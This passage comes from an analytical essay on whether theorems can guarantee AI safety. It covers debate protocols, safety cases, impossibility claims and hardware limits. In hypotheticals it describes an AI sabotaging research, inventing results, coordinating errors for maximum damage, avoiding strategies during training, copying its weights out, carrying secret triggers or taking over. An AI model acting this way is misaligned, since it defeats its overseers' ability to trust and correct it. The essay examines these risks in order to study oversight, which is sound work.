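2. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies for the claim. Alice gains if this differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
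4. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round.

In the final round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

In the prime number example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and that each is equally likely. He is certain that Alice's main claim is false, although he gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't tell which of these estimates is too high. Bob can therefore beat her without factoring the number.

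Bob could try the same strategy against a true argument. If the number is prime, all ten subclaims are true, and a 90% estimate for each is only slightly wrong. But his 0% estimate for the main claim is completely wrong. Alice must earn enough from the small errors to make up for the large one.

The condition for this is called ρ-stability. It requires that if Bob's probabilities give each subclaim at most an ε chance of having the wrong answer, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, however the errors are combined. If the conclusion needs ten subclaims to all be true, ρ is 10. If it needs the support of a majority of nine studies and all nine support it, ρ is 1.8, because at least five studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. If six support it, ρ is 3.

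The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round. If the argument is stable, Bob's largest error can shrink by at most the same factor without costing him anything, so he gains nothing by spreading it over many subclaims. With d levels of splitting, the theorem makes two promises:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is stable, she can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does.
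- For any strategy Alice uses, honest or not, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her average reward to at most p/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where p is the share of questions she answers correctly.

The margin η can be as small as people like, but a smaller margin requires a larger Bob. The second promise holds even without stability, so a dishonest Alice can't benefit from instability. A true but unstable argument may still lose, just as a type checker rejects some safe programs.

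Bob needs a circuit of size at most proportional to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question. Each part of the circuit may also call on Alice's own abilities. This is polynomial extra work if q is fixed and η isn't too small, but it can still be enormous. With nine subclaims, q × 2^(3q) alone is about 1.2 billion.

Distinguishing honest from dishonest play also requires η to be smaller than 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. The bound on Bob's circuit therefore grows at least as fast as ρ²ᵈ, while the complete argument has qᵈ final claims. So the bound shows a saving over examining the complete argument only if ρ² < q and the argument is very deep. Nine studies that all agree would satisfy ρ² < q, but a six-to-three majority would not. Even without this saving, the method can reduce the work of human judges, because they see only the last claim in each debate.

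An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version adds them as authors.

### A strategy nobody knows how to compute

The second promise is that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the proof doesn't give a practical way to find it. The proof starts with Bob treating all combinations of answers as equally likely. Each step then looks for a way Alice could exploit his estimates and adjusts them slightly. The process ends after a limited number of adjustments, so the resulting circuit isn't too large.

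Each adjustment, though, requires knowing the true answers, which can take exponential time to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure "cannot be run", so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar strategy. AISI suspects that exponential time is necessary and asks researchers to prove this or find a counterexample. It would also welcome natural assumptions that make a polynomial-time method possible.

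AISI's list includes several other problems with the protocol. An honest Alice must estimate probabilities accurately to know which subclaim to choose. Bob can't make counterarguments, as he could in the original version of debate. Real arguments also often contain an unstable step. For example, if Alice starts by restating a vague question incorrectly, evidence for her restated version won't help. The theorem needs a way to handle such steps, perhaps by treating accidental mistakes differently from deliberate ones. The list still uses the old definition of stability, so some details may have changed.

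### Guarantees on average and for each input

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is an average over questions drawn from a stated distribution. Under the conditions above, a second theorem shows that if training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then gives nearly his best response, Alice is right on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions. With ε = 0.001, that is more than 99.5%. But she could still be wrong on every question about some rare subject. As with testing, the guarantee may also fail if the questions people ask in practice come from a different distribution.

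Doubly-efficient debate gives a guarantee for each question if the debater on the correct side follows the honest strategy. It does not establish that a trained model will follow that strategy on a particular question.

A model can also prove to a fixed verifier that its answers are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention *Models that prove their own correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) as an example. Suppose such a model outputs 6 as the largest whole number that divides both 48 and 18, and gives −1 and 3 as its proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that −1 × 48 + 3 × 18 = 6. Any whole number that divides both 48 and 18 also divides this sum, so it can't be larger than 6.

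If a user accepts only answers with valid proofs, no model can get a wrong answer accepted, however it was trained. This holds on every input, including ones an attacker chooses. Training can still leave a model unable to prove some of its correct answers, so the rate at which it gives usable answers is an average over inputs. In other interactive proofs, the verifier may have a small chance of accepting a false answer, but that chance comes from the verifier's own random choices, not from the choice of input.

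*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) also uses a single prover. In a doubly-efficient interactive proof, the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does much less work. The paper extends these proofs to computations that consult an oracle, and it covers protocols that are secure only against cheating provers with limited computing power. If such protocols suit AI systems, developers could avoid relying on two models to compete honestly rather than collude. The contract example shows that no single prover can reduce the number of human judgements needed on every task, so these protocols must depend on some additional structure.

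### Does the claim need a mathematical definition?

Aaronson's more basic objection is that theorems like IP = PSPACE apply only to claims that someone has already stated mathematically, and he doubts that anyone can formalise "this AI will do what I want". The objection applies fully to the method that turns formulas into arithmetic, and to models that prove their answers to a fixed algorithm.

Debate avoids part of the problem by using human judgement as an oracle. A judge can decide that a contract clause is unfair without a mathematical definition of fairness. The theorem needs only a procedure for combining such judgements, such as "the contract is acceptable if every clause is fair". But the procedure's answer might not be what people want, for example if two clauses are fair separately but unfair together.

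The claim "This AI will do what I want" is also much broader than a question about one contract. It covers future situations that nobody has described, and no one knows how to split it into claims that people can judge. Debate is better suited to questions about particular actions, such as whether a proposed change to a program introduces a bug.

Even correct answers to such questions may not be enough. Several versions of a program might all do what a user asked, and an AI could choose the one that is easiest to attack later. AISI lists preventing such choices as a separate open problem. Aaronson's objection therefore rules out treating a debate theorem as a proof that an AI is safe, though debate can still be useful. Aaronson still hopes the theory will lead to something exciting.

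### What a debate theorem needs from experiments

A safety case argues, with evidence, that a system is safe to use for a stated purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works out what a safety case based on debate would need. The paper's hypothetical AI does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by inventing results. It works in an isolated data centre, which the company resets after each task.

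The argument has four main claims, and a theorem can support only parts of the first two:

| Claim | What a debate theorem doesn't establish |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the AI to play the debate game well | Training finds the right equilibrium, and the AI hasn't avoided good strategies to stop training from reinforcing them |
| Playing well means giving mostly correct answers | Checking every branch of an argument would lead to the truth, and human judges make few systematic errors |
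| The error rate stays low during use | Continued training corrects changes in behaviour quickly enough |
| The remaining errors can't cause a disaster | The isolation works, and no small set of bad actions could do unacceptable harm |

For the first claim, theorists can prove that good strategies exist for players with realistic computing power. For the second, they can prove that a debate gives nearly the same answer as an examination of every argument and counterargument. But Buhl and colleagues can only hypothesise that such an examination would reach the truth. Some correct research judgements may be hard to defend step by step, and a false argument might succeed by using the same word in different senses at different steps, which a human judge who sees only the last step would miss.

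Using human judges requires further assumptions. Their random mistakes should average out over training, but biases they share won't. Because human time is expensive, a model imitating the judges would probably decide most debates, so developers would also need evidence that the model doesn't misrepresent the judges' views. Buhl and colleagues suggest running trial debates on questions with known answers, though success in mathematics might not carry over to questions that nobody can check.

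Experiments so far give limited support. Buhl and colleagues report that debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters have information the judges lack, as in the experiment with digits. The same improvement hasn't appeared in tests where the debaters have little or no extra information, and a judge overseeing a more intelligent AI may well be in that situation.

The fourth claim is needed because the guarantee holds only on average. If the AI takes 100,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1%, about 100 of them will be wrong. Buhl and colleagues assume that the AI chooses and coordinates these errors to do as much damage as possible. Developers must then show that 100 such actions can't cause a disaster. This might be possible in an isolated data centre, but not where a single action could be catastrophic.

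Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety case this way. They say a major gap is the lack of a reliable method for detecting unexplored strategies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases more generally for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have often used one to justify releasing a system they have already built.

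## What follows for building and governing AI?

People have drawn conflicting lessons from these theorems. Some conclude that nobody can control advanced AI, and others that engineers should build only systems they can verify. Each conclusion also depends on other premises, usually about how AI systems will behave and how much harm a failure would do.

### From "no guarantee" to "no control"

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, concludes that people can't control advanced AI. The strongest argument for this relies on irreversible failures. No general method can certify every AI system, so some chance of failure always remains. An AI that acts billions of times will probably fail eventually, and if that failure ends human control, people won't be able to correct it.

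A survey he co-wrote supports a more modest conclusion. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sort such theorems into five categories:

| Category | Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | No single procedure settles every case | Rice's theorem |
| Induction | Limited experience fits many models | The no-free-lunch theorems |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same data | Inferring what people want from what they do |
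| Trade-offs | The goals conflict | Arrow's theorem, that no way of combining people's rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions |
| Intractability | The computation takes too much time or memory | Exact verification of neural networks |

Neither faster computers nor more evidence can resolve a trade-off. Somebody has to decide which goal to give up, and this may be a political decision.

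The survey concludes that deductive impossibilities "deny 100%-guarantees for security", although people can prove some individual programs correct. In the survey's table of results, Brcic and Yampolskiy list the uncontrollability of AI as proven without full rigour and only "under degenerate conditions". For example, no machine can obey the order "disobey this order", but a machine might still stop whenever someone tells it to.

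One definition of control is the ability to influence a system to bring about the states one wants. This doesn't require certainty. For example, a driver controls a car even though its brakes could fail.

A chance of failure that never reaches zero doesn't make failure inevitable. If the chance of an irreversible failure is 1% every year, the total chance over a century is about 63%. But if it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance stays below 2% forever. Both cases are compatible with the theorems, so Yampolskiy's conclusion depends on evidence about how quickly people can reduce the risk.

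### What "The Alignment Trap" proves

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims that alignment is "founded on a fundamental logical contradiction" and that any one of five lines of proof is enough to show it is impossible. Yao starts from the reasonable premise that more capable systems can do more harm, so people will demand lower failure rates. Yao suggests a limit of one failure in a billion decisions. At that rate, an AI that made 1,000 decisions a second would still fail about once every 11.6 days.

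Nobody can list rules that separate every cat from every dog, but people can label photographs one at a time, and neural networks learn from the labels. The supposed contradiction in teaching an AI to be safe would make this impossible too. The claim is that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task, while teaching safety takes examples that only someone with the full list could produce.

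The soundest of the proofs is about verification. It turns a logical formula with m variables into an AI system with m binary inputs, which acts safely exactly when the inputs make the formula true. The system is safe on every input if and only if the formula is always true, and deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete. This result is close to the older one about ReLU networks.

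Yao says the result also holds when people tolerate some failures, but the proof covers only tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ. If all 2ᵐ inputs are equally likely, a single bad input gives a failure rate of 2⁻ᵐ, so a tolerance below that allows no failures.

The proof doesn't apply to a tolerance of one in a billion once a system has 30 or more input bits, because 2⁻ᵐ shrinks as systems become more complex and is below one in a billion from that point on. Yao nevertheless claims that this tolerance falls within the hard region for any sufficiently complex system. A system with at most 29 input bits has no more than about 540 million possible inputs, so a checker can try them all. For longer inputs, about three billion random tests without a failure could support a claim that the system meets the tolerance, if the tests resembled real use. It might still be hard to compute whether the failure rate is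 just above or just below the limit, but few people need that much precision.

Yao also wrongly claims that the set of safe networks has measure zero, which would mean that random weights have no chance of producing one. As a counterexample, suppose a network outputs ReLU(wx), where the input x lies between 0 and 1, and an output above 1 is harmful. Every weight w up to 1 is safe, so a weight picked at random between 0 and 2 is safe half the time. The proof assumes that an arbitrarily small change in the weights can make any safe network unsafe, but a network with w = 0.5 becomes unsafe only if its weight more than doubles.

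Yao's own simulation also counts against the claim. In it, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. If such policies had measure zero, random sampling would almost certainly have found none.

A further proof is meant to extend measure-zero results from perfect safety to small failure rates, but it reverses which of two sets contains the other. Every system that fails at most once in a million uses also fails at most once in a thousand, so the set of systems meeting the looser limit includes all those meeting the stricter one. Systems that meet the stricter limit can therefore be vanishingly rare even when systems that meet the looser one are common.

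The remaining arguments have other problems:

- Yao argues that training will almost never reach a safe network. This assumes that safe networks form a very thin set and that training avoids such sets, which is nearly the conclusion itself. Training doesn't wander at random, either. A marble in a bowl settles at the lowest point, although a point has no area.
- Yao claims that, for any list of alignment techniques, some AI defeats them all. This is false as stated, because the list could include a technique that replaces every AI with a program that only prints "no".
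- Yao claims that improving an AI's capabilities makes it less safe, and that no feasible network could store all the rules of safety. Both claims rest on verbal arguments, without a calculation.

Yao reports ongoing work to check the main theorems with Lean. This could catch the reversed sets, but Lean would accept the claim that the safe set is thin if someone entered it as an axiom.

Yao gives a better argument for caring about the worst case, which is that a misaligned AI would look for the rare situations in which safeguards fail. This matters if the AI already knows what those situations are, but otherwise finding them may be as hard for the AI as for the people checking it.

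Other researchers have cited these results with varying care. *The Specification Trap* (2025) repeats that Yao "proves" the measure-zero claim, but attributes the difficulty to fixing a specification in advance rather than to alignment itself. It leaves open whether a specification that people keep revising would be easier to verify. Großmann cites only the coNP result and describes it as applying to certain settings with a stringent safety requirement.

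Yao is also milder in the discussion section than in the abstract, calling the results "not a declaration of impossibility". Yao offers three options: limiting AI systems to what people can verify, accepting some unproven risk, or finding new ways to make systems safe by construction. Any of these might be sensible, but the measure-zero claim gives no reason to choose any of them.

### Is alignment "not solvable"?

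Großmann objects to treating alignment as a problem that researchers could solve once and for all. He quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development to stop until researchers have solved alignment. He thinks a solution may never come, and that waiting for one could delay measures people need now.

Großmann bases his claim that alignment is not solvable partly on experiments and partly on worst-case hardness theorems. The theorems leave room for success in restricted settings, but he defends using them because a general guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult cases.

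However, a proof can cover infinitely many cases, as proofs about sorting algorithms do. Those proofs rely on a precise definition of sorting, and alignment has no such definition. Großmann's separate argument that alignment has no stable definition is therefore more important than the hardness results. People disagree about values, and their values change, partly because of AI. For example, using AI agents every day might make people more willing to let AI act independently, and they would then judge the agents by standards the agents had helped to create.

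He also argues that aligned systems can cause harm together. An AI that helps one person submit a comment to a public consultation does no damage, but millions of such comments could overwhelm the officials who have to read them. He therefore recommends continuously monitoring AI's effects on society, holding people responsible for the agents they deploy, and preparing institutions to respond quickly.

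This advice would make sense even if P equaled NP. Someone who thinks a single failure could be fatal might use the same hardness theorems to argue for halting development. The theorems can't settle this disagreement, because they don't give the probability or the size of the harm.

### Safety limits outside the software

Young (2025) argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that software can't provide enough safety by itself. One reason is how hard it can be for an AI to check whether it has understood its instructions. In a simplified model, each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and the instructions rule out some combinations. Finding a consistent interpretation is then the same problem as 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. Young infers that any AI that makes such judgements quickly must leave some cases unchecked, but this applies only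 to the hardest sets of instructions.

Young also argues that no specification can contain all the information in a concept such as harm:

I(O; I) < H(O)

H(O) measures the uncertainty about whether something is harmful, and I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The standard theorem Young cites shows only that I(O; I) can't be larger than H(O). The claim that it must be smaller depends on Young's premise that harm is ambiguous and lies outside the specification. The premise is plausible, but anyone who accepts it has already accepted most of the conclusion.

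Young suggests dividing I(O; I) by H(O) to measure the quality of alignment. This could be misleading. If half of all actions are harmful, a specification that correctly classifies 90% of harmful actions and 90% of harmless ones scores about 0.53, but one that classifies every action wrongly scores a perfect 1, because reversing its answers would make them all correct.

The practical proposal is more convincing. Young wants hardware to limit a robot's speed, force and reach in ways its software can't override, much as a circuit breaker cuts the power when the current is too high. An engineer can check that a simple device limits a robot arm to a certain force without having to analyse the AI that controls the arm.

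A limit on force prevents only the harms that need more force than it allows. A weak robot arm could still hand a patient the wrong medicine. For an AI without a body, a limit on outgoing data might stop it from copying its weights elsewhere, but not from sending a one-line command. Young presents hardware limits as a complement to safer software and says the work is still in progress.

### Designing systems for verification

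Hardness theorems can also be a reason to design AI systems that people can verify. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose a framework with three parts. A world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The general hardness results don't rule out this kind of verification, because engineers can avoid building the systems that are hardest to check.

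Suppose a company wants to prove that its warehouse robot never hits a person who is standing still. In the world model, the robot can stop within 3 metres, and it brakes whenever its sensors detect someone within 4 metres. The verifier proves that the robot always stops in time. Then somebody spills water on the floor, and the robot needs 6 metres to stop and hits someone, even though the proof contains no mistake.

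Großmann makes this kind of objection. The guarantee depends on the chosen specification and world model, and he thinks it is a strong assumption that the model will be accurate enough in an open, changing environment.

A defender could answer that the model only has to be cautious, not exact. If it allows for any stopping distance up to 8 metres and the robot starts braking at 9, the proof covers wet floors as well. The robot can also test its brakes regularly and shut down if they perform worse than the model allows. These precautions make the robot slower, but a company might accept that.

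This answer works when only a few measurable quantities matter. It is much harder to write a cautious model of how millions of people will respond to an AI's advice. A model that allowed for every possible response would make almost any advice look unsafe.

Doubts about the model also limit how strong the guarantee can be. If the verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most one in a billion when the model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, the company can promise only that the overall chance of harm is at most about 1%. It could lower that figure by testing the brakes better, but not by making the proof more precise. The framework makes it clearer what to test because engineers have to write down their assumptions about the world.

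### The case for more theory

Geoffrey Irving, who helped to propose debate as a safety method, wants much more investment in theory. He was chief scientist at AISI before co-founding Resolution, a research organisation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argues that AI companies have no direct evidence about superintelligence because they have tested only weaker models. A Go program trained against a weak opponent, he says, learns tricks that beat that opponent and then loses badly to a strong one. An AI might similarly learn to satisfy supervisors who can't recognise its mistakes.

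Irving sees three ways to study systems that don't exist yet. Researchers can train models as close to them as possible, design small experiments around an obstacle they expect, or write down a mathematical model. He says companies mainly train models and do hardly any theory.

He wants theorists to model an AI that relies on powerful heuristics, or rules of thumb, and ask whether people could still supervise it with the help of other AI systems. He says nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that any current method would work reliably. The existing debate theorems don't prove this because they apply only to arguments that debaters can break down into steps.

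Irving considers mistakes about alignment harder to correct than mistakes about capability. Developers can try again if they notice that a new model is too weak, but not if it takes over the world. He illustrates the risk with a hypothetical 20% chance that each new superintelligent model takes over, which would leave only about a 33% chance of getting through five such models safely.

Resolution plans to work on several approaches at once, including learning theory, complexity theory, philosophy and the "personas" that models pick up from human text. Irving expects AI to speed up theoretical work because computers can check proofs. Computers can't check as easily whether a definition describes real AI systems, and he regards finding good definitions as the creative part. Yao's paper, which language models helped to produce, suggests that a lot depends on the definitions.

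The history of debate gives his case mixed support. Experiments with human debaters first revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments, and theorists then described it precisely and designed protocols to avoid it. 80,000 Hours reports that Resolution also plans small experiments, so it wouldn't rely on theory alone to find every obstacle.

Irving wants researchers to value a well-understood obstacle as much as a solution, as complexity theorists do with the barriers to settling P versus NP. Such an obstacle might justify a pause or a safer but slower training method. He thinks AI development should slow down now, without waiting for a theorem. He also accepts that companies might be right to rely on experiments.

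### How a safety case can use a theorem

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. It counts training as part of development, so a regulator that adopted this principle could ask for a safety case before a training run.

A theorem can support one step of a safety case, while other evidence has to support its assumptions. For the cautious version of the warehouse robot, the argument might look like this:

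| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The robot can always stop within 8 metres | Brake tests on wet and dry floors |
| Its sensors detect anyone within 9 metres | Sensor tests in the warehouse |
| If both claims hold, it never hits a person who is standing still | A proof |
| It creates no other serious danger | A review by people who know the site |

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* stresses that a safety case applies to a particular context. If the company moves the robot to an icy loading bay, the proof remains valid, but the brake tests no longer support its assumption.

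Impossibility theorems are useful for rejecting weak arguments. If a developer argues that a model has no secret trigger phrase because it passed millions of tests, a reviewer can reject the argument without running the model. The theorem shows that the developer needs other evidence, but it doesn't show that the model has a trigger.

Theorems can also help regulators avoid impractical rules. Nobody can currently prove that a large language model never gives a harmful answer, so a law that required such a proof might allow only models too limited to be useful. A regulator could instead require developers who rely on a proof to state which inputs it covers, what property it establishes and what it assumes.

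The limits of black-box testing are a good reason to let auditors see a model's weights. Großmann reports that researchers have also shown that external filters are insufficient in some constructed cases, and that they infer from this that safety requires access to a model's internals. But auditors may be unable to analyse the weights in a reasonable time, so regulators need to decide in advance what happens when an audit is inconclusive. For the most dangerous uses, they could treat an inconclusive audit as a failure, as a sound verifier does. They could accept statistical evidence for uses where developers can correct mistakes.
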